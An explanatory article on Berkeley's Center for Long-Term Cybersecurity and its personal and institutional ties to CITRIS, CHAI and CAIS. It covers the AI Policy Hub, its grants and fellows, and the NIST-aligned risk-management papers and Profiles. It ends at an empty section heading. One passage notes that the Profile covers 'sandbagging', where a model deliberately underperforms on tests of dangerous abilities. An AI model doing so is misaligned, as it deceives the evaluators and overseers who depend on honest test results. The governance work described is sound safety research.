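# The Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and its ties to other Berkeley AI safety and governance groups

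## The groups involved and the kinds of tie between them

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) is a research centre at the School of Information of the University of California, Berkeley. It studies the future of digital security, and its AI Security Initiative works on how companies and governments should manage the risks of artificial intelligence. CLTC has ties of varying strength with three of the other groups in and around Berkeley that work on related questions. The CITRIS Policy Lab is a technology policy group inside a University of California research institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre on the Berkeley campus, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco. Some people have been affiliated with more than one of these groups, and several have since changed jobs, so readers can easily mistake a name on a paper or web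 page for an agreement between organisations.

### The four bodies

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) dates from 2015. UC Berkeley's *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, lists the centre's two aims as looking ahead at digital security and widening the range of people in the field. Much of its work has little to do with AI. Its *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* covers the cyber defence of Taiwan, an arts contest and a network of cybersecurity clinics. Ann Cleaveland is the centre's executive director, according to MIT's profile page *Ann Cleaveland*, and also chairs the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics, which she co-founded in 2021.

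The AI Security Initiative began in 2019. Its researchers study how to anticipate and measure the risks of AI systems, write guidance for the people who build and use them, and sit on bodies that draft technical standards. According to Tech Policy Press' *Deepika Raman*, Raman leads one current line of work, on "red lines", or levels of risk that nobody should tolerate. The Initiative has to find much of its own money. In the 2026 advertisement, UC Berkeley set aside a fifth of the director's time for raising funds from foundations and donors, and a quarter for the director's own research. Nada Madkour's Substack profile, *Nada Madkour*, now lists her as director of the Initiative. Many of the ties to other groups run through Jessica Newman, who held the job earlier.

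The CITRIS Policy Lab started in 2018 and is now called CITRIS Tech Policy. Its parent, CITRIS, is a research institute of the wider University of California, so the lab is not part of the School of Information and does not report to CLTC. The University of California created the lab to connect researchers with policymakers and appointed Brandie Nonnecke its first director in late 2018. Nonnecke has since left. Camille Crittenden, who co-founded the lab, now directs it and is also executive director of CITRIS, according to CITRIS's *Camille Crittenden*. The lab covers a broader range of topics than the AI Security Initiative, including responsible AI, data privacy, automated propaganda on social media, broadband access and health technology.

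CHAI is the most technical of the Berkeley groups. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded and leads it, and Mark Nitzberg is its executive director. According to the summary on the Alignment Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)* page, it aims to prevent unfriendly AI from being built through research on "provably beneficial behaviour". Roughly, that means designing systems that can be shown, ideally by mathematical argument, to serve human preferences. CHAI's *Our People* page lists professors at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton as well as Berkeley, and a few researchers who study policy, the area where its interests are closest to CLTC's.

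The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), by contrast, is a nonprofit separate from the university. It does research, trains newcomers to the field and lobbies for measures against large-scale risks from AI. It also gives outside researchers free time on its *Compute Cluster* of 80 high-end graphics processors. In June 2026 it appointed Devin Kim, formerly of Elon Musk's company xAI, as president and opened a national security institute in Washington, as it announced in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). Its link to Berkeley is its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, who earned his doctorate there. His advisers were Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Dan Hendrycks*.

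The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, another campus group, studies existential threats from new military technologies. It started with $1.86 million from the charity Founders Pledge, according to the charity's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*. Newman has sat on the lab's faculty advisory board, according to *Jessica Newman*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Berkeley AI Research Lab, a computer science group on campus, overlaps with CHAI because Nitzberg also runs the lab's outreach.

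### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The papers that CLTC researchers wrote with Hendrycks and Nonnecke give guidance on using the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023 (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*). Its use is voluntary, but Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, argue that it can still influence developers, because insurers or courts may come to expect them to follow it as part of due care, and because legislators sometimes make voluntary standards binding. The framework divides risk management into four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes in detail. Map means working out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong,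 so that an organisation can decide whether to build it. Measure means testing the system against those risks, before release and regularly afterwards. Manage means deciding which risks to avoid, reduce or accept, and in what order. Govern covers the policies and lines of responsibility that the other three depend on. Each function is broken down into numbered outcomes; under Map 5.1, for instance, an organisation estimates the likelihood and size of every impact it has identified. Because the framework applies to every sector and every kind of AI, NIST and others also write Profiles that adapt it to one class of system, such as NIST's July 2024 Profile for generative AI. NIST is now revising the framework, and its *Executive Summary* (2023) carries a notice that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to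 climate change.

### What counts as a tie

An institutional tie is a link between two organisations themselves, such as a shared programme or a grant to both. A personal tie exists because one person works with, or belongs to, both. A rough test is whether the tie survives when that person changes jobs. A personal tie usually doesn't, while an institutional tie continues until one of the organisations ends it or the money runs out, though in practice it may become inactive if nobody who cares about it remains.

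A jointly run programme is the clearest institutional tie. In 2022, CLTC and the CITRIS Policy Lab launched the AI Policy Hub, which trained Berkeley graduate students in AI policy with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* describes it as a partnership between the two groups. Running a joint programme requires people with authority in both groups to agree on money, staff and selection, and both groups put their names to the result. But a joint programme isn't evidence of any other tie between them, and a launch announcement doesn't establish whether the fellowship is still running four years later.

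Joint authorship is good evidence that people worked together, often for months, and agreed on a text, but they sign it as individuals. Academics do not normally need their centre's consent to write with someone from another centre, and the other centre may not know about the paper until it appears. A centre that issues a paper under its own name takes responsibility for the contents, but this does not commit the co-author's employer.

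Affiliations are harder to weigh, because the word can mean anything from regular shared work to little more than a line on a web page. Newman's CNAS profile lists her as an "Affiliated Scholar" of the CITRIS Policy Lab, and the title alone doesn't show which kind of tie this is. Such listings also go out of date. The same profile still lists Newman as director of the AI Security Initiative, the post Madkour now holds. An old CITRIS staff page lists Nonnecke as director of the Policy Lab, while the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) now lists her as its Senior Policy Director. An undated affiliation is therefore weak evidence of a current tie, though it may be good evidence of where someone once worked.

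An even weaker tie is the review of a draft. Barrett and colleagues asked reviewers to judge their guidance against set criteria, including whether it was clear, would impose unreasonable costs and fitted existing standards. If someone at CHAI or CAIS comments on a CLTC draft, that shows only that the authors knew whom to ask and got a reply. The reviewer may have disliked the paper, or the authors may have ignored the advice. Either way, the reviewer's employer has not endorsed anything, so an acknowledgement in a report should not be counted as cooperation between centres.

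Shared funding can also suggest ties that may not exist. In July 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of $25,000 for the AI Security Initiative's work on AI standards. According to Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* page, a further grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate organisation that also employs Russell's assistant at CHAI, would support related work. An Open Philanthropy fellowship supported Hendrycks's research too, according to the World Economic Forum. A diagram linking the foundation to everyone it paid would make CLTC, CHAI and CAIS look like a cluster. The payments show that one funder, with a programme on risks from advanced AI, thought each recipient worth supporting, but not that the recipients planned anything together or even knew of one another's grants. Only a grant that names two bodies as partners in one project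 would show that, and such a grant would itself be an institutional tie.

### A hard case: four authors, one address

*Actionable Guidance* shows how difficult these distinctions can be to apply. It first appeared in June 2022 and has four authors: Anthony Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke. Both the original and the revised version of February 2023 give only one address under their names, "UC Berkeley", so a quick reader could take the paper for the work of one university team.

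The four had different affiliations. Barrett was a visiting scholar with CLTC's AI Security Initiative but lived in Washington, according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthony M. Barrett*, so his Berkeley address doesn't show where he worked. Newman directed the Initiative, and Nonnecke ran the CITRIS Policy Lab. Hendrycks came from the computer science doctoral program and now heads CAIS. Berkeley has many staff and students, so the address they share doesn't show whether their groups had signed an agreement or the four had simply met at a workshop. The title page doesn't mention CLTC, the CITRIS Policy Lab, or CAIS.

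Hendrycks signed *Actionable Guidance* with a Berkeley address. Readers who know him from his post at CAIS may also mistake the paper for a joint product of CLTC and CAIS, but a co-author's other or later employer is not a party to a paper just because the co-author is now famous for working there. The same applies to Nonnecke and ARI.

Newman and Nonnecke each directed a group, so their writing a paper together is some evidence that the groups cooperate. Directors can commit their groups by assigning staff or spending from a budget, and the topics they write about likely reflect their groups' interests. But writing a paper does not by itself use those powers, and Nonnecke could have written her share of this one in her own time, without CITRIS funding.

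The address is not the only evidence linking the paper to CLTC. Barrett and colleagues drew some of their ideas from earlier submissions to NIST and cite a 2022 CLTC document as an example. The Initiative had also received money the year before for work on AI standards, the paper's subject. The paper most likely grew out of the Initiative's own programme, and Hendrycks and Nonnecke joined it as individuals. This is an inference from circumstantial evidence, and a grant agreement or a statement from the other groups could overturn it.

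The address can also hide a real link. CLTC and the CITRIS Policy Lab became institutional partners in 2022, the year the paper came out, as the AI Policy Hub shows. The address doesn't show this partnership, because the same two words would have appeared under the four names even if the Hub had never opened.

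## The AI Policy Hub, run jointly with the CITRIS Policy Lab

CITRIS (2022) announced on 15 March 2022 that the AI Security Initiative and the CITRIS Policy Lab would jointly run the AI Policy Hub, open it that spring and bring in the first graduate students in the autumn. Jessica Newman, then head of the Initiative, and Brandie Nonnecke, then head of the Policy Lab, co-directed the Hub and also wrote papers together.

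*AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium*, CITRIS's report on an April 2023 event, introduces Newman as a CITRIS affiliated scholar, so a reader could easily miss that she led the Hub on CLTC's behalf. CLTC took part through the Initiative rather than as a whole centre. The Hub was an arrangement between two units of the University of California, which is probably easier to set up, and to let lapse, than a contract between independent organisations.

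### Two grants from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute has published two web pages about its support for the Hub, with the same title and almost the same text, so they look like two copies of one record. The first, *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), dates from July 2023 and leaves the amount blank. The second, from that October, lists $600,000.

The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists a $450,000 grant for the Hub, and its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists one for $600,000. The Hub also appears in both of the funder's yearly lists, *2022 Grants* and *2023 Grants*, so the blank page must belong to the 2022 grant. The grants total $1.05 million, or about $58,000 for each of the 18 students who eventually went through the Hub, though some of the money presumably paid for staff and events. Both grant figures are "recommended" amounts,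 which may differ slightly from what the university received.

UC Berkeley was the formal recipient each time, but the funder described the project as housed at both the Initiative and the Policy Lab. The grants are therefore evidence that the two groups were partners, not only that they shared a donor. The 2023 report also lists $481,000 that the institute recommended that year for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's work with CHAI, and $22,000 for CAIS. One funder thus supported work at CLTC, the CITRIS Policy Lab, CHAI and CAIS in a single year, but only the Hub grant joined any of them in one project.

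Newman had once worked for this funder, the Future of Life Institute. An old Stanford HAI profile, *Jessica Cussins Newman*, lists her as an AI Policy Specialist at the institute and a research fellow at CLTC. According to an OECD profile, *Jessica Cussins*, she was already leading the AI Security Initiative while she worked at the institute, so the two roles overlapped at some point after the Initiative began in 2019. CNAS lists the institute among her past employers, and the staff list in the institute's 2022 report omits her. She had probably left before the first grant, and had certainly left by the time the institute compiled that list.

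So people at the institute knew one of the Hub's directors before they paid for it, which may well have helped the proposal get considered. This doesn't show that Newman had any part in the decision, or that the institute chose the fellows or their topics. If anything, the topics suggest that it didn't. The institute's stated mission is to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, and in 2023 it was campaigning for a pause in advanced AI development, but several of the fellows it paid for worked on much more ordinary problems, such as the use of AI in court.

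### How a fellowship year worked

The Hub took six Berkeley graduate students a year. CITRIS named them in *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort*, *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows* and *AI Policy Hub welcomes new class of fellows*. The announcements don't include selection criteria or the number of applicants. Nonnecke praised the first group for its range of backgrounds and disciplines. Five of the six students in the second group came from one department, while the third group drew from a much broader range of departments.

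| Year | Fellows | Level or field | Closing symposium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Alexander Asemota, Micah Carroll, Angela Jin, Zoe Kahn, Zhouyan Liu, Cedric Whitney | Five doctoral students, one master's student | 20 April 2023, with Stuart Russell and Pamela Samuelson |
| 2023–24 | Marwa Abdulhai, Jessica Dai, Ritwik Gupta, Christian Ikeokwu, Janiya Peters, Guru Vamsi Policharla | Electrical engineering and computer sciences (five), information (one) | 2024, with Ken Goldberg among the speakers |
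| 2024–25 | Syomantak Chaudhuri, Jaiden Fairoze, Mengyu Han, Audrey Mitchell, Ezinne Nwankwo, Laura Pathak | Electrical engineering and computer sciences (three), public policy, law, social welfare | 22 April 2025, with Gideon Lichfield |

Each fellow spent the academic year on one topic and developed policy recommendations about it. According to the funder's description, the fellows had faculty and staff mentors and met outside experts, and the Hub ran practical training sessions and put them in touch with policymakers. In spring the fellows presented their work at a public symposium, which CITRIS's *Shaping Technology Policy* describes as a yearly event. Its speakers included Samuelson, a law professor, Goldberg, a roboticist, and Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*.

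The directors' own policy contacts gave fellows a way to reach officials, though these contacts are not evidence that any official used a fellow's work. Newman sat on OECD expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability, and had advised the White House science office and the California legislature. In February 2025, halfway through the third cohort's year, the speaker of the California State Assembly appointed Nonnecke to the five-member board of the state's privacy regulator, as CITRIS reported in *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*.

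CITRIS puts the number of faculty advisers at 11 but does not name them, so it is unclear whether any belonged to CHAI. Russell, who leads CHAI, gave a keynote at the first symposium, but a single talk is weak evidence that CHAI faculty advised the Hub. The CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub* lists CHAI among the Berkeley centres with which the Hub collaborated, but does not describe what the collaboration involved. The list also includes the College of Engineering, the public policy school and a law and technology centre, and some entries may simply reflect the directors' own appointments. Nonnecke, for instance, held posts at both the Goldman School of Public Policy and the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, according to a biography from NISO (2025), a standards body for libraries and publishers. Carroll's fellowship is firmer evidence of a link with CHAI than a place on this list.

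### What the fellows studied

The CITRIS Policy Lab described each of the third cohort's projects in a line. Chaudhuri's was the most mathematical. It concerned differential privacy, a way of adding random noise to a computation so that the result reveals very little about any one person in the data. Formally, a procedure M has this property at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

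P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11 when ε is 0.1, and about 2.72 when ε is 1. A smaller ε therefore means better privacy, but it requires more noise, which usually makes a model trained on the data less accurate.

The organisation that holds the data usually picks one ε for everybody. Chaudhuri studied how users could set their own levels without making the model unreliable. Applying the most cautious user's setting to everyone reduces accuracy, but ignoring that setting makes the choice worthless. One possible answer is to give less weight to the data of people who ask for more protection. User-set levels appeal to policymakers because a privacy law could then offer people a real choice of level, whereas today they can usually only accept a company's terms or leave. The lab's summary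 gives no figures for how much such a choice would reduce accuracy.

Fairoze worked on cryptographic ways to verify where AI systems come from. CITRIS's *2025 UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium* (2025) lists the topic as cryptography for AI auditing. The basic tool is the digital signature. A developer signs something with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge it. An auditor could then confirm a system's origin without taking the developer's word for it. A signature shows only who vouched for a system, so an auditor would still have to test whether the system was safe.

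Han, a master's student at the public policy school, looked at how to collect reports of AI incidents so that governments can base rules on evidence. This is difficult because news coverage overrepresents dramatic failures and companies have reasons not to report their own. The project was close to Newman's work for the OECD and is the clearest match between a fellow's topic and a co-director's policy role. In the other three projects, Mitchell examined safeguards for AI in legal proceedings, Nwankwo wrote guidance on data-driven tools in social services, and Pathak studied how to involve the people affected by an AI system in its design and use.

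These summaries describe the fellows' subjects and aims but not their results, so they can't be used to judge the quality of the research. There is even less evidence of influence. CITRIS wrote in March 2026 that the fellows had "helped to embed technical defense into national policy", but it named no fellow, law or agency, so the claim can't be checked. CITRIS does document that the Hub trained 18 people and gave them a public platform, which was a substantial joint output for two small groups regardless of what happened to the recommendations.

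### Changes of staff and the Hub's present state

Both founding directors have since left the posts they held when the Hub opened. Nonnecke left first. CITRIS still called her director of the Policy Lab in October 2024, according to its news list, and still treated her as one of its own in a January 2025 notice. By 20 June 2025 she had moved to the advocacy group ARI, where she signed *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (Nonnecke, 2025) as Senior Policy Director. She therefore most likely moved in the first half of 2025, around the time of the Hub's last known symposium. ARI's staff page, *Brandie Nonnecke*, lists all her Berkeley posts as former.

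CITRIS renamed the lab in the same period. Its *Policy* news list has a headline about "Policy Lab affiliates" on 26 March 2025 and a notice from "the CITRIS Tech Policy initiative" on 8 August. The new name may be connected to the change of director, but CITRIS does not link the two in these notices.

The change of director at the AI Security Initiative is harder to date because the profiles of Madkour and Newman are undated and inconsistent. Madkour's Substack profile lists her as director, but her Tech Policy Press biography lists her as a non-resident research fellow and senior standards researcher. CNAS and Tech Policy Press still list Newman as both director of the Initiative and co-director of the Hub. A UC Berkeley job advertisement shows that the university was looking for a new director in early 2026, so Madkour most likely took over after that and the other profiles are out of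 date. She may also have been filling the post temporarily when the university advertised it.

The Hub appears to have been inactive since the spring of 2025, though no source states that it has closed. No source shows it taking fellows after the 2024–25 cohort. CITRIS's retrospective of 11 March 2026 counts three cohorts and describes their work in the past tense. A fourth cohort on the usual timetable would have been halfway through its year by then, so there was almost certainly no 2025–26 group. CITRIS announced the third cohort in early September 2024, but its policy news up to 28 October 2026 includes no later cohort or call for applications. The Policy Lab's own page still describes the Hub in the present tense, but the newest item on the page is the April 2025 symposium, so it may be out of date.

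The two obvious explanations are money and staff. The Future of Life Institute marks its 2022 grants as "completed" and its 2023 funds as "allocated", so the Hub may have spent what it had. The Hub also lost Nonnecke within months of the third symposium. CITRIS gives no reason in its retrospective. Both may have contributed, since a new director would have had to raise money for a programme someone else designed.

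Meanwhile, CITRIS ran a graduate short course on technology policy in autumn 2025 and began a responsible technology fellowship with California state departments, which places students in government internships. The fellowship is open to undergraduates and graduates from Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz, and CITRIS was taking applications for 2026–27 in late October 2026. It partly overlaps with the Hub, but CITRIS's notices name state departments as the partners, not CLTC. The closest thing to a continued link between CITRIS and CLTC is Berkeley's first Tech Policy Week, in October 2025, whose closing summit CITRIS hosted with the Goldman School and the School of Information. CLTC belongs to the School of Information, but the School's role doesn't necessarily involve CLTC, and a week of events is a weaker tie than a jointly run programme.

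## Joint papers on AI risk management with Dan Hendrycks and Brandie Nonnecke

In *Actionable Guidance* (2022), Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke proposed guidance on catastrophic risks, a topic NIST had barely addressed in developing the AI RMF. NIST's 2021 concept paper mentioned AI scenarios that could bring "catastrophic risks to society", but it described them as a challenge and gave developers no steps to follow. NIST had also indicated that it wanted guidance organisations could act on, rather than high-level principles. Barrett and colleagues assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write this guidance itself, so they drafted short passages for it to insert. They found that the framework NIST released in January 2023 still discussed catastrophic risk mostly as a challenge. In the revised paper, they matched their guidance to the framework's numbered outcomes so that companies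 could use it whether or not NIST adopted it.

The Initiative and the CITRIS Policy Lab had already compiled expert comments together on the framework's first draft, according to the lab's *National AI Guidance*. These comments were submitted to NIST on 28 April 2022 and built on comments from that January. Nonnecke's lab was working with the Initiative on the same framework weeks before the paper came out, so her part in the paper looks less like a purely personal project than the title page suggests.

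Open Philanthropy funded the paper, though the authors don't give an amount. *Future Proof?* (Barrett, 2023), a set of slides for a standards audience, lists Barrett's second job as senior policy analyst at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had its own Open Philanthropy grant for related work. Some of the money for the paper may therefore have come through the Initiative.

### What the 2022 paper recommended

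Barrett and colleagues set ten criteria for guidance for immediate use. It had to be clear, cheap enough not to hold back useful products, and compatible with companies' existing risk management. Each piece had to stand alone, so that NIST could reject one without losing the rest, and had to remain safe to use for about ten years. If nobody could measure a risk, a company should at least be able to document how it had dealt with it. They put topics that didn't meet these criteria on a list for later.

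Four areas passed. The guidance on unintended uses and misuse borrows the "misuse case" from cybersecurity, meaning a way someone could cause harm with a system, deliberately or by accident. A company lists these cases and notes whether each is an attack on the system or a way of using the system to attack someone else. It then decides which uses to forbid, and repeats the exercise at least once a year. The guidance on catastrophic-risk factors extends the company's risk assessment to society as a whole and to longer periods. Under this guidance, assessors keep a scenario even if it is unlikely or they can't yet measure it. The guidance also includes an argument from self-interest, that a disaster for society would probably damage the company's sales and reputation and expose it to lawsuits.

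The human rights guidance turns United Nations principles into questions, such as whether a system could enable unlawful surveillance. Under this guidance, companies should also give people a way to seek redress. The reporting guidance covers what to disclose to users and others about risks and incidents, and which details to withhold because they would help an attacker.

### An illustration: rating a model release

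The paper's most concrete tool is a five-level scale for the size of a possible harm. It comes almost word for word from Table H-3 of NIST SP 800-30, a guide to assessing information security risks. In a hypothetical example that is not from the paper, a company plans to release a language model that summarises documents, and hospitals, banks and an electricity company intend to build on it. Testers find that the model occasionally drops the word "not" from long texts.

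| Rating | Effect, as NIST defines it | What it could mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Negligible | A few users notice an odd sentence |
| Low | Limited, with minor harm or loss | A bank spends a day correcting summaries |
| Moderate | Serious, but without deaths or life-threatening injuries | A hospital has to postpone many appointments |
| High | Severe or catastrophic, such as a death or major financial loss | A patient dies after receiving a drug that the notes ruled out |
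| Very high | More than one severe or catastrophic effect | Patients die in several hospitals and a power cut affects a region |

Barrett and colleagues kept NIST's five levels and definitions. NIST's list of who might suffer already included individuals, other organisations and the nation, so the patient's death would count as "high" on the original scale too. Barrett and colleagues added "society as a whole" to that list. Their main addition is a list, under "high", of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

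One factor is correlated failure. Hospitals and an electricity company normally fail for unrelated reasons, but here they share a model and could make the same mistake at the same time. Another is harm that builds up across society, such as several banks using the model's summaries to judge loan applicants and all disadvantaging the same people. The list also includes badly specified goals and high-impact uses beyond the intended one. For example, the model might have learned to leave out bad news if the company had trained it to please readers, and a customer might use the summariser to sort emergency calls.

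The notes on harms that build up draw on comments to NIST by the Future of Life Institute, which also funded the AI Policy Hub. One type, "accrued risk", involves events that are unlikely in the short term but become likely over time. If an accident has a 2% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so an assessor who looked only at the first year would miss most of the risk.

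The scale is less useful for comparing large models. Nearly all of them have many possible uses beyond the intended one, so an assessor who treated that factor as decisive would rate them all "high" and learn little about which were more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding numerical estimates for such models, such as the number of possible deaths, because two scenarios with the same rating could differ enormously in size. The scale also leaves out likelihood, which the company has to estimate separately.

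### From a proposal to a Profile

The 2022 paper also called on NIST to write a Profile for general-purpose AI, meaning systems people can adapt to many tasks. It argued that a separate document would place most of the cost on the few developers of the largest models. Firms building products on those models would need only parts of it, and makers of small, single-purpose systems could ignore it. The authors also wrote that they might develop some of the harder guidance themselves. CLTC published version 1.0 of its own Profile in late 2023, after several workshops and two public drafts. According to Barrett's slides from that October, more than 70 people had given feedback.

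Version 1.1 followed in January 2025. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists nine steps as the minimum for anyone who uses it. Under these steps, a developer sets limits on the risks it will accept, lists foreseeable uses and misuses, and works out whether the model could cause catastrophic harm. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, then test the model for dangerous abilities. The developer tracks serious risks that nobody can yet measure, applies controls throughout the model's life, and reports its findings to customers, regulators and affected communities. It reviews all these steps before each major decision to continue or stop.

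The remaining step divides responsibility between companies. The company that knows much more about a risk, or is much better able to reduce it, should deal with it. For instance, the original developer would normally test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because a small firm that rents access to the model is poorly placed to do so.

Some of the Profile's controls are quite specific. It advises developers to increase the computing power used to train their most advanced models by no more than about three times at each stage, and to test after each increase so that they can catch a dangerous ability while it is still weak. Developers who plan to let anyone download a model are advised to offer it first in a more restricted form, for long enough to see whether problems emerge, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The 2022 paper already included the threefold limit,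 but only as something for developers to "consider". The Profile is longer and firmer, and drops that word for both the threefold limit and red teams.

Version 1.1 also covers newer concerns, including "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities, and situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. It adds material from NIST's 2024 Profile for generative AI, and a separate guide by the same authors links its steps to the EU AI Act. Its guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, is limited because its authors thought too little was known about them in practice to give much useful advice.

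### The test on four models

Barrett, Newman and colleagues tested version 1.0 of the Profile on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (2023) describes their method. For each model, they looked for public evidence that the developer had followed each step of the guidance, then rated its fulfilment high, medium or low, or "unclear" where they found too little information. An appendix to the Profile gives their reasons for each rating.

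The exercise tested the guidance at least as much as the models. The authors wanted to know whether the guidance could work in practice, and they claimed only that the exercise helped illustrate what its main steps mean for real systems. They applied the steps after the companies had finished their work, whereas a developer would use them while building a model. They also had no inside access, so the ratings depended heavily on what each company had disclosed. A careful but secretive company could be rated "unclear" and do worse than one that published a good account of mediocre work.

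A retrospective test also can't show that the Profile makes models safer. That would require following developers who used it during training and comparing their decisions with those of developers who didn't. The authors repeated the test on newer models for version 1.1, in a separate document, which at least shows that they treated testing as a regular part of each update.

### Use, and the objection that nobody has to comply

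There is little available evidence that the Profile is used. The OECD includes it in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, on a page titled *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS) and Foundation Models*, but with a disclaimer that the OECD has neither vetted nor endorsed the entries. The page's space for users to describe their experience is empty, but this is weak evidence about actual use, since a company could follow the Profile for years without telling the OECD.

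For version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues took actions from NIST's generative AI Profile, but this doesn't show that NIST took anything from them. They said they hoped to inform NIST's work, and they thanked Apostol Vassilev, a co-author of NIST guidance on secure software, for comments. Model developers also commented on drafts. These contacts helped Barrett and colleagues reach the people they wanted to influence, but they don't show that those people used the work.

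One objection is that developers can ignore voluntary guidance whenever following it becomes expensive. The authors originally replied that courts, insurers and lawmakers might come to rely on NIST's framework. That defends the framework better than it defends the Profile, because a court that treats a federal agency's guidance as a sign of due care need not treat a university's supplement the same way.

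By late 2023 the authors were calling for binding rules. Nonnecke, Barrett and Newman wrote a policy brief for US and EU policymakers, which CITRIS summarises in *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards*. They wanted governments to require developers of advanced AI to follow suitable standards, to ensure that models are adequately tested before release, and to penalise developers who don't comply. Hendrycks did not sign the brief, according to CITRIS, but he did sign the December 2023 article, which also called for mandatory standards. That article cited the recent leadership crisis at OpenAI as a sign of how fragile voluntary promises can be.

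They therefore largely accepted the objection, and saw voluntary guidance as a first step towards law. Barrett argued in the slides that the EU AI Act left many important details to standards that nobody had yet written. If a law requires developers to manage risk properly, someone has to work out what that involves, and a tested document could save regulators time. This is a reasonable case for writing the Profile, but only if regulators or standards bodies use its contents. In the United States that became less likely in one respect in January 2025, when the government rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had imposed reporting requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The authors had already finished version 1.1 and had to add notes about the change.

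### Who signed each version

| Date | Document | Authors | Hendrycks's affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, revised February 2023 | *Actionable Guidance* | Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman, Nonnecke | UC Berkeley |
| Late 2023 | Profile, version 1.0 | Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke, Hendrycks, Murphy, Jackson | "Recent UC Berkeley PhD graduate", in the December 2023 article |
| January 2025 | Profile, version 1.1 | Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke, Madkour, Hendrycks, Murphy, Jackson, Raman | Berkeley AI Research Lab |
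| February 2026 | Agentic AI Profile | Madkour, Newman, Raman, Jackson, Murphy, Yuan | Not an author |

Madkour posted a copy of version 1.1 online on 30 June 2025, under the title *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025). Hendrycks is still one of its eight authors, but his name is easy to miss because the cover lists them in two rows of four and he is first in the second row. Someone who reads only the first row would conclude that he had dropped out.

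The title page lists Hendrycks under the Berkeley AI Research Lab, with a note that affiliations may date from the authors' main work on an earlier version. The December 2023 article already described him as a graduate, so the listing most likely refers to his time as a doctoral student. That article's author biographies also list him as founder and executive director of CAIS, so he had a role there before version 1.1 came out, unless the site updated the biography later.

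CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* adds to the confusion by including Hendrycks among Nonnecke's "CLTC colleagues". The Profile lists Barrett and five of the other authors under CLTC's AI Security Initiative, but not Hendrycks. CITRIS probably used the phrase loosely to mean everyone on the project outside its own lab.

Hendrycks was involved through a personal tie that probably began while he was at Berkeley, not through a partnership between CLTC and CAIS. The title page does not list CAIS as an affiliation, and the funders named in version 1.1 are Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The authors also thank Ann Cleaveland, CLTC's executive director, for hosting the project. The 2022 paper cites Hendrycks's earlier research on machine learning safety where it discusses unexpected abilities in large models.

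Nonnecke's involvement is closer to an institutional tie. Version 1.1 lists her under the CITRIS Policy Lab, and CITRIS presented the document as partly the lab's own work. This and the joint comments to NIST in 2022 suggest that the lab itself supported the project, although CITRIS doesn't mention any contribution of staff or money.

Neither Hendrycks nor Nonnecke co-wrote the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which CLTC published in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the 67-page document extends the NIST framework to AI agents, a subject that version 1.1 had postponed. It grades agents from L0 (under direct human control) to L5 (people only observe) and calls for emergency shutdown and detailed activity logs at the top two levels. Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management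 Profile* advertises the Initiative's launch event, with Raman presenting and Madkour chairing the panel.

Of the four people who wrote the 2022 paper, only Newman remains on the new author list. This doesn't indicate a break with CAIS or CITRIS, since Nonnecke had already left Berkeley for ARI, and Barrett, the lead author of all the earlier versions, is missing too. CLTC researchers had also published related work without Hendrycks or Nonnecke, including a 2024 paper on testing models for dangerous abilities by Barrett, Jackson, Murphy, Madkour and Newman, so the Initiative could evidently continue this line of work without either outside co-author.

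## People and papers shared with the Center for Human-Compatible AI

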